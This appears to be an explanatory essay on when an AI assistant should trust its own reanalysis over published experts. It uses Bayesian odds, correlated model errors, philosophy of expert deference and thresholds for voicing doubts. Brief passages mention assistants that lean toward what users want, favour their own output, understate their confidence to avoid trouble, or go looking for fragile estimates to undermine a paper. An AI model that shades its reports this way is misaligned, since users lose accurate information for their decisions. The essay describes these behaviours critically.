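Before publishing any scores, the physicists also took the disputed answers back to the experts who had written them. Otherwise, they would have reported five expert errors as failures by Astra. In the astrophysics case, the total was already circulating when Torrey did the check. If a specialist needed an hour for each flag, all 872 would take about 22 working weeks, and most of that work would fall on people who had not asked for the audit.

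The models also had different tasks. Astra was trying to solve a problem, and the disagreement appeared only when someone compared its answer with the expert's. In the audit, as with Thelwall's prompt, the task was to look for errors, and a model given that task can nearly always find something to object to. This is another reason for an assistant to work out its own result first, as it should when it reanalyses data.

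For the training study, that means calculating the expected standard error from the reported standard deviation, then listing the ordinary reasons why the economists' figure might be smaller. The assistant would probably think of an adjustment for earlier earnings. It could look for one in the methods section, and if the paper doesn't mention any, the user could ask the economists whether they made one before anyone calls the $8 a mistake.

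## How likely the paper is wrong when the assistant disagrees with it

When an assistant gets $6 and the economists got $24, the chance that the paper is wrong depends on how common serious errors are and how often the assistant contradicts sound papers. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines the two. Here, a paper is "wrong" if it has an error that changes its conclusion, and "sound" otherwise.

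Suppose 10% of comparable papers are wrong, and the assistant disagrees with 80% of the wrong papers (its hit rate) and 20% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented, because measured rates vary too much by field, model and task for one set to fit them all.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let D stand for the assistant's disagreement with the paper, and P(wrong | D) for the probability that the paper is wrong given that disagreement. Bayes' rule states:

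P(wrong | D) = P(D | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(D)

The same formula holds with "sound" in place of "wrong". Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(D) and leaves:

P(wrong | D) / P(sound | D) = [P(wrong) / P(sound)] × [P(D | wrong) / P(D | sound)]

So the odds that the paper is wrong, given the disagreement, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, the likelihood ratio would be 40, the odds 40 to 9 and the probability about 82%.

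The same figures are easier to see as counts, for an assistant that screens 1,000 papers of which 100 are wrong.

| | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong papers flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sound papers flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Chance that a flagged paper is wrong | 31% | 82% |

With the higher false-alarm rate, the economists' paper is still more likely to be sound than wrong after the assistant contradicts it. A better hit rate would hardly help, since even a 100% hit rate would raise the probability that the paper is wrong only from 31% to 36%. Hit rates may already be close to 100% for some kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best model found 99% of the errors in their benchmark of policy evaluation papers when each paper contained one error. Nearly all further improvement in a model like that would have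 to come from raising fewer false alarms.

If the assistant had agreed with the paper by also obtaining about $24, the likelihood ratio would have been 20/80, and the chance that the paper is wrong would have fallen from 10% to about 3%.

### Searching many papers, or one paper many times

The assistant that screened 1,000 papers would give its user 260 flags, 180 of them false. Real searches can produce a larger share of flags that don't matter. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

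A smaller check by *The Economist* gives a rough idea of how many papers in such journals have serious errors. The magazine worked with a verification firm called Refine to examine 100 random papers from the top five journals (quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). Several AI models and a quick human review flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. If the same share of Schwartz and colleagues' articles had grave errors, and their workflow flagged all of those, they would be about 445 of the 3,460 flagged articles, or 13%. The workflow isn't meant to evaluate articles, and a user who knows only that it found a discrepancy should raise their estimate of the chance of a grave error only slightly above the original 10%.

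Checking each flag again helps a great deal if the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same invented rates, a second check of the 260 flagged papers would confirm 64 of the 80 true flags and 36 of the 180 false ones, so 64% of the remaining flags would be right.

The same problem arises when an assistant analyses one paper in many ways. Suppose it tries ten analyses, each with an independent 20% chance of contradicting a sound paper. The chance that at least one contradicts it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the paper is wrong, at least one will almost certainly contradict it, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. A user who hears that "one analysis makes the effect disappear" should put the chance that the paper is wrong at about 11%, not 31%.

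Such an analysis is often easy to find. Schwartz and colleagues tested how much the estimates in 1,908 articles depended on small amounts of data. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. That estimate was not necessarily the article's main one, but an assistant trying to undermine the paper could still use it.

### Repeated runs and second models

Suppose the assistant runs its analysis three times and gets about $6 each time. If the runs are independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. The odds become 64 to 9, and the chance that the paper is wrong rises to 88%.

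Now suppose the runs are fully correlated. The file has a column called "weekly pay" that leaves out overtime, the economists used a different column, and the assistant picks "weekly pay" every time. The second and third runs were bound to agree with the first, so they add no evidence. The likelihood ratio is still 4, and the probability that the paper is wrong is still 31%.

Making the runs slightly independent adds very little evidence. Suppose the three runs share one reading of the data 90% of the time and are independent otherwise. All three will then contradict a wrong paper 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8³) and a sound one 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2³). The likelihood ratio is about 4.3, and the probability that the paper is wrong is 32%.

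A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for at least some models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent answers that n correlated ones are worth:

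effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1. The models were small, and a leading model may behave differently, but *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal documents. One of its four models, Gemini-3.5-Flash, was asked each of 30 questions twelve times and never changed its answer to any of them. Taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed the models' accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

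Running the model more times cannot solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If one dataset in ten has a misleading column like "weekly pay", a majority vote of a thousand runs will still get about one dataset in ten wrong. Asking the model to think differently each time may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, and concluded that it doesn't work.

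Repeating an analysis does help catch random slips. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting among a model's answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because the wrong attempts went wrong in different places. An assistant that joins two files incorrectly in one run may join them correctly in the next. If the first run gives $6 and the second $24, the assistant either made a mistake in at least one run or made different choices in the two, and it should find out which before it doubts the economists.

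A second model from another company is a better check than a rerun, but it still isn't independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

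A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This problem may not fade as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

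In these tests the models chose from a short list of answers, so two models could easily give the same answer by chance. But two models that made unrelated mistakes in the training data would be unlikely to both get $6. Their agreement is therefore good evidence against a random slip, but weak evidence against a misreading that both are prone to.

### Which checks move the probability most

The more a check's result would differ between a wrong paper and a sound one, the more useful the check is. The checks an assistant can run rank roughly as follows, most useful first. The order is a judgement, and the probabilities are illustrative.

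1. Finding the exact line or choice that causes the gap. If moving 100 supervisors out of the trained group turns $24 into $6, anyone can look at that line and see whether it is a mistake. If the cause turns out to be a defensible choice, such as how to treat missing records, the chance of an error falls almost to zero. No other check can move the probability so far in both directions.
2. Finding arithmetic that cannot be right on any reading. If a table reports that exactly 40% of 12 workers found jobs, there is an error somewhere, because no whole number of workers gives that share. Such an error may be only a misprint, so this check shows that a mistake exists more reliably than it shows that the conclusion fails. In mathematics a counterexample has the same force.
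3. Recovering the reported number before changing anything. An assistant that can produce the $24 has probably understood the file, which rules out most explanations that involve its own mistakes, missing data or an incomplete description. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow also starts by reproducing the published results, partly as a check on its own understanding.
4. Running the authors' code. If the code prints $6, the published number is in serious doubt. The more common result is $24, which moves the probability very little, since code with a mistake in it will print the same wrong answer every time. This check is valuable mainly because it makes the first and third much easier.
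5. Asking a specialist. A labour economist who had the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the assistant, but made independent mistakes, would raise the probability from 31% to 64% by agreeing with it. Real specialists should have fewer false alarms in their own field.
6. Asking a second model. If it shares the first model's reading of the data half the time and is independent otherwise, its agreement raises the probability from 31% to only 40%.

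The assistant should do these steps in a different order, starting with the code, because it has to be able to produce both numbers before it can search for the line that causes the gap. The next table shows what happens to the 260 flagged papers at the two most useful steps, again with invented figures.

| | Wrong papers | Sound papers | Chance that the paper is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant contradicts the paper | 80 | 180 | 31% |
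| It recovers the reported number, and the gap remains | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| It finds the cause of the gap, which is a plain mistake | 65 | 2 | 97% |

The first step removes 150 sound papers because most of the false flags came from the assistant's mistakes or from information it lacked. The second step removes most of the remaining 30, which involve defensible choices. The two steps also remove 15 wrong papers, some because the authors shared too little for anyone to reproduce their number. Failing to confirm an error in those papers does not show that they are correct.

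### When the inputs are uncertain

This calculation is reliable only if the rates that go into it are accurate. If the assistant flags 80% of the papers that are wrong, the chance that a flagged paper is wrong can be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on what share of all papers are wrong and how often the assistant flags a correct one.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 50% |
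|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 82% | 31% | 15% |
| 25% | 93% | 57% | 35% |

A base rate from another field or period can therefore mislead badly. Among the mathematics preprints that Gehrunger describes in Proofs and Prompts, about 6% of the older papers had a major error, compared with about 1.5% of the newest. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a flagged preprint has a 20% chance of a major error if it is old and a 6% chance if it is new. Cowen's excerpt also reports a much higher rate among papers written by AI, with an AI verifier finding at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000. Some of those findings may be false alarms, but if the true share were 84%, even this unreliable assistant would be correct about roughly 96% of the papers it flagged.

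The false-alarm rate is often unknown, and the assistant's own confidence is a poor substitute for it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found verifiers' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to show when a person no longer needs to check. A user can set a lower limit on the false-alarm rate by counting how many papers the assistant flags. If it flags 78 of 100 ordinary papers, and 10 of the 100 are wrong, it must have flagged at least 68 of the 90 sound ones. Its false-alarm rate is then at least 76%, and a flag raises the probability that a paper is wrong from 10% to no more than 13%.

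Users also don't choose papers at random. A few months before an AI found a mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper, his co-author had pointed out the same mistake to him, so the average error rate in mathematics didn't apply to that paper. If users' doubts make them twice as likely to bring in a wrong paper as a sound one, the odds before the check are 2 to 9 instead of 1 to 9, and a disagreement raises the probability that the paper is wrong to 47%. But a user who doubts the training study only because they dislike such programmes gives the assistant no reason to raise the base rate. And if the user doubted it because $24 seemed too large, and the assistant then objects that $24 is too large, the doubt and the objection count as one piece of evidence.

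An audit from October 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret results when the target was picked in advance. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* describes how AI agents examined 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their work on inequality. Two models audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their findings. The audit reports 147 major problems, with at least one in 69% of the papers. Kelkar (2026) writes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the audit's author is anonymous and shared no data or code. Zucman replied that his and Saez's own code and data are public and that other researchers have scrutinised the work for years.

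Nobody can tell how much of the 69% is due to these papers and how much to the auditors' false-alarm rate without the same audit of comparable economists' papers. Some of the listed problems are choices that other economists might defend, such as counting all corporate tax as paid by shareholders. According to the audit, 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction overstate the papers' claims. Biased papers would produce that pattern, but so would agents that looked harder for overstatement than understatement. Running the same agents with the same instructions on papers that argue the opposite would help separate the two explanations.

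## When to defer to experts

An assistant that calculates $6 where economists published $24 could simply take their word for it. People treat doctors and engineers this way every day, and the argument for it is short:

1. The economists know the field, and their own study, better than the assistant does.
2. Reviewers have checked the work.
3. When a less expert judge disagrees with a more expert one, the less expert judge is more likely to be mistaken.
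4. The assistant should therefore adopt the published view that training raised earnings by $24 a week.

### Whether the premises hold

The economists probably know more about how the programme chose its workers and why some earnings records are missing. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. But a labour economics study also raises questions outside that subject, such as whether a line of code puts 100 supervisors in the trained group. The Institute for Replication found coding errors in about a quarter of the economics articles it checked, all from leading journals.

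Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts expertise more generally. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. That is a reason to distrust an economist's hunch about next year's wages, but checking a standard error is a different kind of task. Even if experts and novices were equally bad at something, that would be no reason to prefer the novice's answer.

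Reviewers probably did check the study's design, but they seldom see the data or run the code.

Less expert judges tend to be mistaken more often, but how much more depends on the kind of disagreement and on how often the assistant raises false alarms. In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra was right in about five out of six disputes with the physicists who wrote the problems. In the invented example used earlier, changing the false alarm rate moved the chance that a contradicted paper is wrong from 31% to 82%. Once the assistant's error rates are known, the economists' titles provide no further evidence about who is right.

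The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If there is a 69% chance that the economists are right, the assistant should be 69% confident in their result. The assistant would need a reason to disregard its own analysis entirely before adopting their result outright.

### Preemption

Linda Zagzebski offers such a reason in a 2012 book on authority over what to believe. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she writes that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. She calls this preemption. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may also want to avoid a fine, but doesn't weigh the fine in deciding to stop. An assistant that deferred to the economists this way would believe their figure of $24, and would have believed $40 if they had published that instead.

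The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, whose theory of political authority Zagzebski adapts. Suppose, for example, that the economists answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the assistant answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the economists will be right on 27 of those. If the assistant always adopts their answer, it gets 90 right. If it keeps its own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, it gets 80 right.

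Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that it is better to follow the authority except when one knows it is wrong. Suppose the assistant can point to an apparent slip in five of the 34 disagreements, and is right about four of them. If it overrides the economists in those five cases and defers in the rest, it gets 93 answers right. Raz's argument assumes there is no other relevant information, but an assistant with the data often has some.

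Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous instruction can show that someone is not an authority. Her example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the instruction as outrageous only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, and preemption rules out that comparison.

Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) finds a further problem when the two sides agree. If the assistant had calculated $24 itself, it would have better grounds for believing the figure than someone who had only read the abstract. But under preemption, it would have to discard its calculation and rely on the economists' word alone.

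Preemption, which means replacing your own judgement with an expert's instead of weighing the two, is most attractive when your own judgement is biased. Lackey describes someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If that person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own, the bias affects the weighing too. Assistants may have a similar problem, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. But an assistant with this bias should let someone else compare its analysis with the study's, and nobody can do that if it defers without mentioning the flaw it thinks it found.

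### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with the other evidence, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. If the assistant's belief already came from the economists' article, for example, adding them would count the article twice.

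An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and knows the diagnosis only because a competent colleague told her. Lackey thinks she shouldn't state it flatly, even though she knows it is true, because she couldn't explain it if the patient asked. An assistant is in the same position if it repeats the $24 from an abstract, or if it announces $6 and can't show how it got that figure.

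This account doesn't specify how much weight the assistant should give the economists, and part of it is risky advice for users. Lackey suggests that people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can still judge who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Language models explain things clearly and patiently whether or not they are right, so a user who chose on those grounds might often prefer the assistant for a bad reason. Lackey does require an expert to be reliable, but such a user cannot tell whether the assistant or the economists are more reliable.

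### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied how much weight to give each opinion most carefully for two people who are equally reliable. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads, where one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen argues that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Each friend feels sure of their own sum, but they knew in advance that they would both feel that way.

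Adam Elga defends the same conclusion, known as the equal weight view. Suppose someone assumed a 70% chance of being right in every disagreement with an equally good judge. After 100 disagreements, they would believe that they had been right in about 70 and were therefore the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach that belief without checking any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly argues that when two friends disagree and one has in fact reasoned correctly, that friend may stand firm, because the other's mistake is a real difference between them. Christensen replies that the disagreement is just as much evidence that the first friend made a mistake. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he says that the two camps are mainly divided over whether someone can dismiss a disagreement by relying on the disputed reasoning. In practice, an assistant that has made a mistake usually can't tell, so if it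 followed Kelly's rule, it would also stand firm when it was wrong.

Giving a friend's answer equal weight still allows for rejecting an absurd one. Christensen would dismiss the friend's answer if it were $450, more than the whole bill. Comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not made that comparison.

Elga's general rule also covers people who are not equals. A person's confidence that they are right should match the chance they would have given themselves beforehand, if they had known the circumstances of the disagreement but set aside the disputed reasoning. For an assistant, this means asking how often it is right in disagreements of the same kind. When it has rebuilt an analysis without the original code, a gap of $18 is common and usually isn't caused by an error in the paper. When it can name a line of code that miscounts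 workers, it is right much more often. The description of the circumstances has to stay general, because if it included "and my analysis is correct", the assistant would always conclude that it was right.

### How a novice can judge experts

Goldman asks how someone who cannot judge a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence, and a user can apply them to the assistant as well as the economists.

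| Goldman's evidence | The economists | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | Their article, and their answers to objections | Code and output that the user can rerun |
| Agreement from other experts | Other studies of training programmes | Other models, which often share its mistakes |
| Appraisals and credentials | Degrees, posts, acceptance by a journal | Scores on tests |
| Interests and biases | Significant results are easier to publish | No career at stake, but it may lean towards what the user asked for |
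| Track record | How often their earlier findings held up | How often its earlier challenges proved right |

Goldman warns against judging experts by how polished their arguments are, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. He gives more weight to whether one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly cannot. He also notes that financial interests can bias experts, and cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

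Agreement is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He states the condition in terms of probability. If expert X believes a claim, agreement from expert Y adds evidence only if:

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

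A co-author who never opened the data file would have signed the article even if the code was wrong. Having five authors instead of one may therefore be no better evidence that the code is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of which expert to trust. A lay person cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse a century from now, but anyone in the right place that day can. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can settle disputes between experts. That seems right for a dispute about labour market theory, but a novice can settle some disagreements about a dataset by looking, as with the eclipse on the day. Once the assistant has found the line of code that counts supervisors as trained, the user can check it against the list of people who took the programme.

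### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Gregory Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and that on most questions they should believe whatever the experts collectively believe. In his example, two equally good judges put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. An outsider who knew only those figures would say 60%, and Lewis sees no reason for either judge to answer differently.

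An AI assistant should be especially suspicious of arguments that seem to refute a whole profession. A student in an introductory economics class may conclude that a minimum wage must cost jobs. Economists know that argument and are still divided, so they probably know something the student doesn't. An assistant that spots an "obvious" flaw in a standard method is often in the student's position.

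In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against deferring to experts by default. He thinks the right amount of deference depends on what experts gain by being right. Traders lose money when they misprice a stock, so an outsider will seldom beat them, but central bankers may lose nothing by following a bad policy, so an outsider can sometimes see that they are wrong. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose tight monetary policy he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars before the bank changed course in 2013.

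In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky got the Bank of Japan example wrong and that the error undermines a key point of the book. Japan's growth did not improve dramatically after 2013. Inflation also stayed low, so the looser policy that Yudkowsky favoured may never have been fully tested. Either way, the episode does not show that Yudkowsky knew better than the bank.

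His point about incentives holds despite his bad example, and it fits published research fairly well. Researchers benefit from a significant result and rarely suffer for an undetected coding error. But Lewis has a good answer to such arguments, which is that critics who have shown why experts might be wrong must still show why they themselves would do better. An assistant may be right to distrust the economists' code and still make an error in its own analysis, such as joining files by row number.

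Another problem with modesty is that it applies to itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so the view requires anyone who holds it to become less confident in it. Lewis admits that his own view has this problem and makes an exception for it, which he concedes is inelegant. An assistant's developers can avoid the problem by treating deference as a policy and testing whether more of it makes the assistant's answers more accurate on papers whose errors are already known.

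Another objection is that deference can slow a whole community's progress toward the right answer. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If each guess is 90% the average so far and 10% the person's own observation, about half of the first person's error remains after 1,000 guesses.

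Lewis's solution is to keep two probabilities, one based on your own reasoning and one that also accounts for what others think. He recommends acting on the second but usually reporting the first, so that other people can combine independent opinions. An assistant can report both. Its own analysis gives $6, but because it often contradicts sound papers, it might put the chance that this paper is wrong at only 31%.

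### A paper, a consensus and a method

Lewis's argument is about what experts believe collectively, but the economists' article is one study. About half of the social science papers that SCORE tested replicated, so publication is a weak reason to believe a result. A consensus based on many independent studies deserves much more deference.

Suppose the economists' study is one of ten on similar training programmes, each with a standard error of $8, and the other nine report an average gain of $12 a week. With the economists' $24 included, the average of all ten is $13.20. If the assistant is right and their figure should be $6, the average falls to $11.40, with a confidence interval from about $6 to $16. The error would overturn the paper but hardly affect the consensus, so the assistant would be wrong to tell the user that training programmes don't work.

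Ten studies that agree would provide much less evidence if they all used the same payroll file, and that file wrongly listed supervisors as trained, because they would all contain the same error. A preference for publishing significant results can also push every published estimate in the same direction, and adding more studies does not remove a shared bias. Before relying on a consensus, the assistant should check whether the studies used different data and whether studies that found no effect were also published.

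Deferring to a method is different from deferring to a paper, because a method can be sound even if the paper that uses it is wrong. Specialists who have used a method for decades have usually seen it fail in some circumstances and learned to avoid those. In the astrophysics audit, specialists knew not to rely on a single calibration, as the AI's correction did. But researchers may also use a method mainly because their teachers did, and in that case its popularity is weak evidence that it works. An assistant can often test the method directly. For example, it can generate artificial data in which training raises earnings by exactly $12, apply the method many times and see whether the estimates average $12.

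### Four hard cases

An arithmetic error is the easiest case. Suppose the article says that 620 of 1,000 trained workers found jobs and calls this 26%. The assistant should not defer, and none of these philosophers would require it to. Even Lewis would expect the experts to change their minds once they saw the division. The assistant should still defer to the economists about what went wrong, because they know whether the 620 or the 26% is wrong and the assistant doesn't.

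A standard modelling choice can look wrong to an outsider. Suppose economists studying a training programme compare the earnings of trained and untrained workers without adjusting for the jobs they held afterwards, and the assistant objects. Cleaners earn $400 a week and technicians $520, whether or not they had the training, and the programme raised the share of technicians from 20% to 40%. That raises average earnings by $24 a week (20% of $120). If the assistant compares cleaners only with cleaners and technicians only with technicians, the gain disappears, because the adjustment removes the training's effect on which jobs people get. When nearly every specialist makes a choice that looks wrong, there is probably a reason for it, and the assistant should look for that reason before objecting. If it can't find one, it should give the specialists' practice more weight than its own objection.

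When a field has a poor replication record, an assistant has less reason to defer to a paper's authors, but its own objections are no stronger. If only half of the field's findings replicate, the assistant should be about 50% confident in a new one before it reads the paper. It can say so, but it needs separate evidence to claim that the paper contains a mistake.

The hardest case is an assistant that usually beats the experts on problems with checkable answers but can't explain its answer this time. Christensen describes a similar case, in which two people can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime without knowing how. Both are nearly always right, so each should take the other seriously when they disagree. An assistant that has won five out of six similar disputes should, by Elga's rule, be about 83% confident that it is right again. It still should not state its conclusion flatly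 by Lackey's standard, because it could not answer questions about that conclusion. It can satisfy both by reporting its answer, its record and the fact that it has no explanation. The record has to come from similar disputes, so Astra's success on numerical physics problems is little help with a question of judgement.

### How an assistant differs from a lay person

Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no opinions about the subject worth relying on, an assistant has read widely in economics and may know more statistics than some authors. But it lacks an expert's familiarity with the particular study, and its skill varies from task to task, so it can't settle once and for all whether it is the economists' equal. It may be their equal at checking a formula but not at deciding how to treat workers whose records are missing.

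An assistant has an advantage over the economists because it has no career that depends on the result. It can still be biased, and its bias may change with the request, as Claude Code's verdicts did when researchers asked it to favour a hypothesis. A user can look for this kind of bias by asking again in neutral words, which is harder to do with an author who has spent five years on a paper.

An assistant doesn't attend seminars where a colleague might explain why everyone in the field uses a certain method, and it loses no reputation when it is wrong. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, discusses a guideline that people who testify outside their own field should qualify what they say if listeners may take it as expert testimony. The guideline also suits assistants well, because a fluent statistical criticism sounds like an expert's.

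An assistant's mistakes are more serious because the same mistake can reach many users. A lay person who misreads a column in the data misleads a few friends, but if 500 users give an assistant the same article and it misreads "weekly pay" each time, all 500 hear the same false criticism. Users who compare notes may think they have independent confirmation, when by Goldman's condition they have almost none. Scale doesn't justify always deferring, though, because if the economists did put the supervisors in the wrong group, an assistant that deferred to them would give all 500 users the wrong figure.

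## What to tell the user

How strongly an assistant doubts a paper should depend only on the evidence. Whether it should voice the doubt also depends on how much hearing it would help the user if the doubt is right and harm them if it is wrong. An assistant that confuses these two questions will misstate its confidence, for example by telling an official that the chance of an error is 5% when its estimate is 31%, because 5% is less likely to cause trouble.

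### When a doubt is worth voicing

Let p be the probability that the paper has a real flaw, meaning here one that changes its conclusion. Let B be the benefit to the user of a correct challenge and C the cost of a false one, both compared with saying nothing. Challenging the paper does more good than harm on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the assistant should speak when:

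p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. The threshold is 10% if B is 9 and C is 1, and 95% if B is 1 and C is 19.

Both thresholds can apply to the same user. Suppose an official is deciding whether to fund the training programme. If the assistant reports that it got $6 and puts the chance of a serious error at 31%, a false alarm means someone loses perhaps a day checking the code. Saying outright that the paper is wrong helps the official only slightly more if there is an error, because the report was already a warning, but if there is no error it could lead them to cancel a good programme. The table assigns invented values to these outcomes.

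| | Paper is wrong | Paper is sound | Average if p is 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about the gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the gap and the 31% | 9 | −1 | about 2 |
| Say that the paper is wrong | 10 | −20 | about −11 |

The assistant should tell the official about the gap but should not say that the paper is wrong. The probability that the paper is wrong is 31%, which combines the base rate of serious errors with the assistant's own error rates. Reporting the gap instead of staying silent gains 9 if the paper is wrong and loses 1 if it is right, so the assistant should report the gap when that probability is above 10%. Calling the paper wrong instead of just reporting the gap gains 1 more if the paper is wrong and loses 19 more if it is right, so the assistant should do that only when the probability is above 95%.

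If the assistant could only call the paper wrong or say nothing, the threshold would be 67% (20/30), and at 31% it should say nothing. An assistant that can't express partial confidence therefore has to hide doubts its user would want to know about.

The rule needs adjusting when the user would benefit from hearing about the gap even if the economists made no mistake. An official may be in this position, because a fragile result is a weak basis for spending money. A "false" challenge then does no harm, so the assistant should mention the gap however small p is. If 500 people ask about the same paper, B and C both grow 500 times, so the threshold stays the same unless the false challenge also starts a public rumour.

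The rule also covers only the choice between telling the user about the flaw now and never telling them. If the assistant could check in ten minutes whether it joined the files correctly, it should do that first.

### Silence, a discrepancy or a verdict

The most cautious policy is to report only the published conclusion, that training raised earnings by $24 a week. The paper is more likely to be sound than wrong, and if the assistant has misread a column, its error won't mislead anyone. This policy is right once the assistant has traced the gap between its result and the paper's to its own mistake.

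Otherwise, silence is misleading, because a user who asks for a reanalysis of a dataset will assume that the assistant would have mentioned a different answer. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The $6 result meets that test even if the economists are right, because the official believes that the data straightforwardly show a gain of $24.

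An assistant that finds a 31% chance of a serious error should tell the user and explain the figure carefully. Some users may take it to mean "the paper is wrong" and end up with less accurate beliefs than if they had been told nothing, but an assistant that hid its results whenever it expected a misunderstanding would be making the user's decisions for them.

Reporting the discrepancy with its possible causes avoids both problems, since the assistant claims only what it knows. But a long enough list of causes can never be wrong, and a lay person who receives seven explanations with no indication of which is likely has learned little. The assistant should therefore rank the causes and give probabilities.

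Users often want a verdict, and the assistant should give one when the evidence is strong enough. In the invented figures used earlier, once the assistant has traced the gap to the miscounted supervisors, the chance of a conclusion-changing error is about 97%. That is above the 95% threshold, so the assistant should say plainly that the paper has an error that removes its main result. Saying "There may be some inconsistencies" would understate the evidence. When the chance is 31%, the assistant should not give a verdict, because it would be mistaken about 69% of the time if it called such papers wrong and about 31% of the time if it called them right.

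### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

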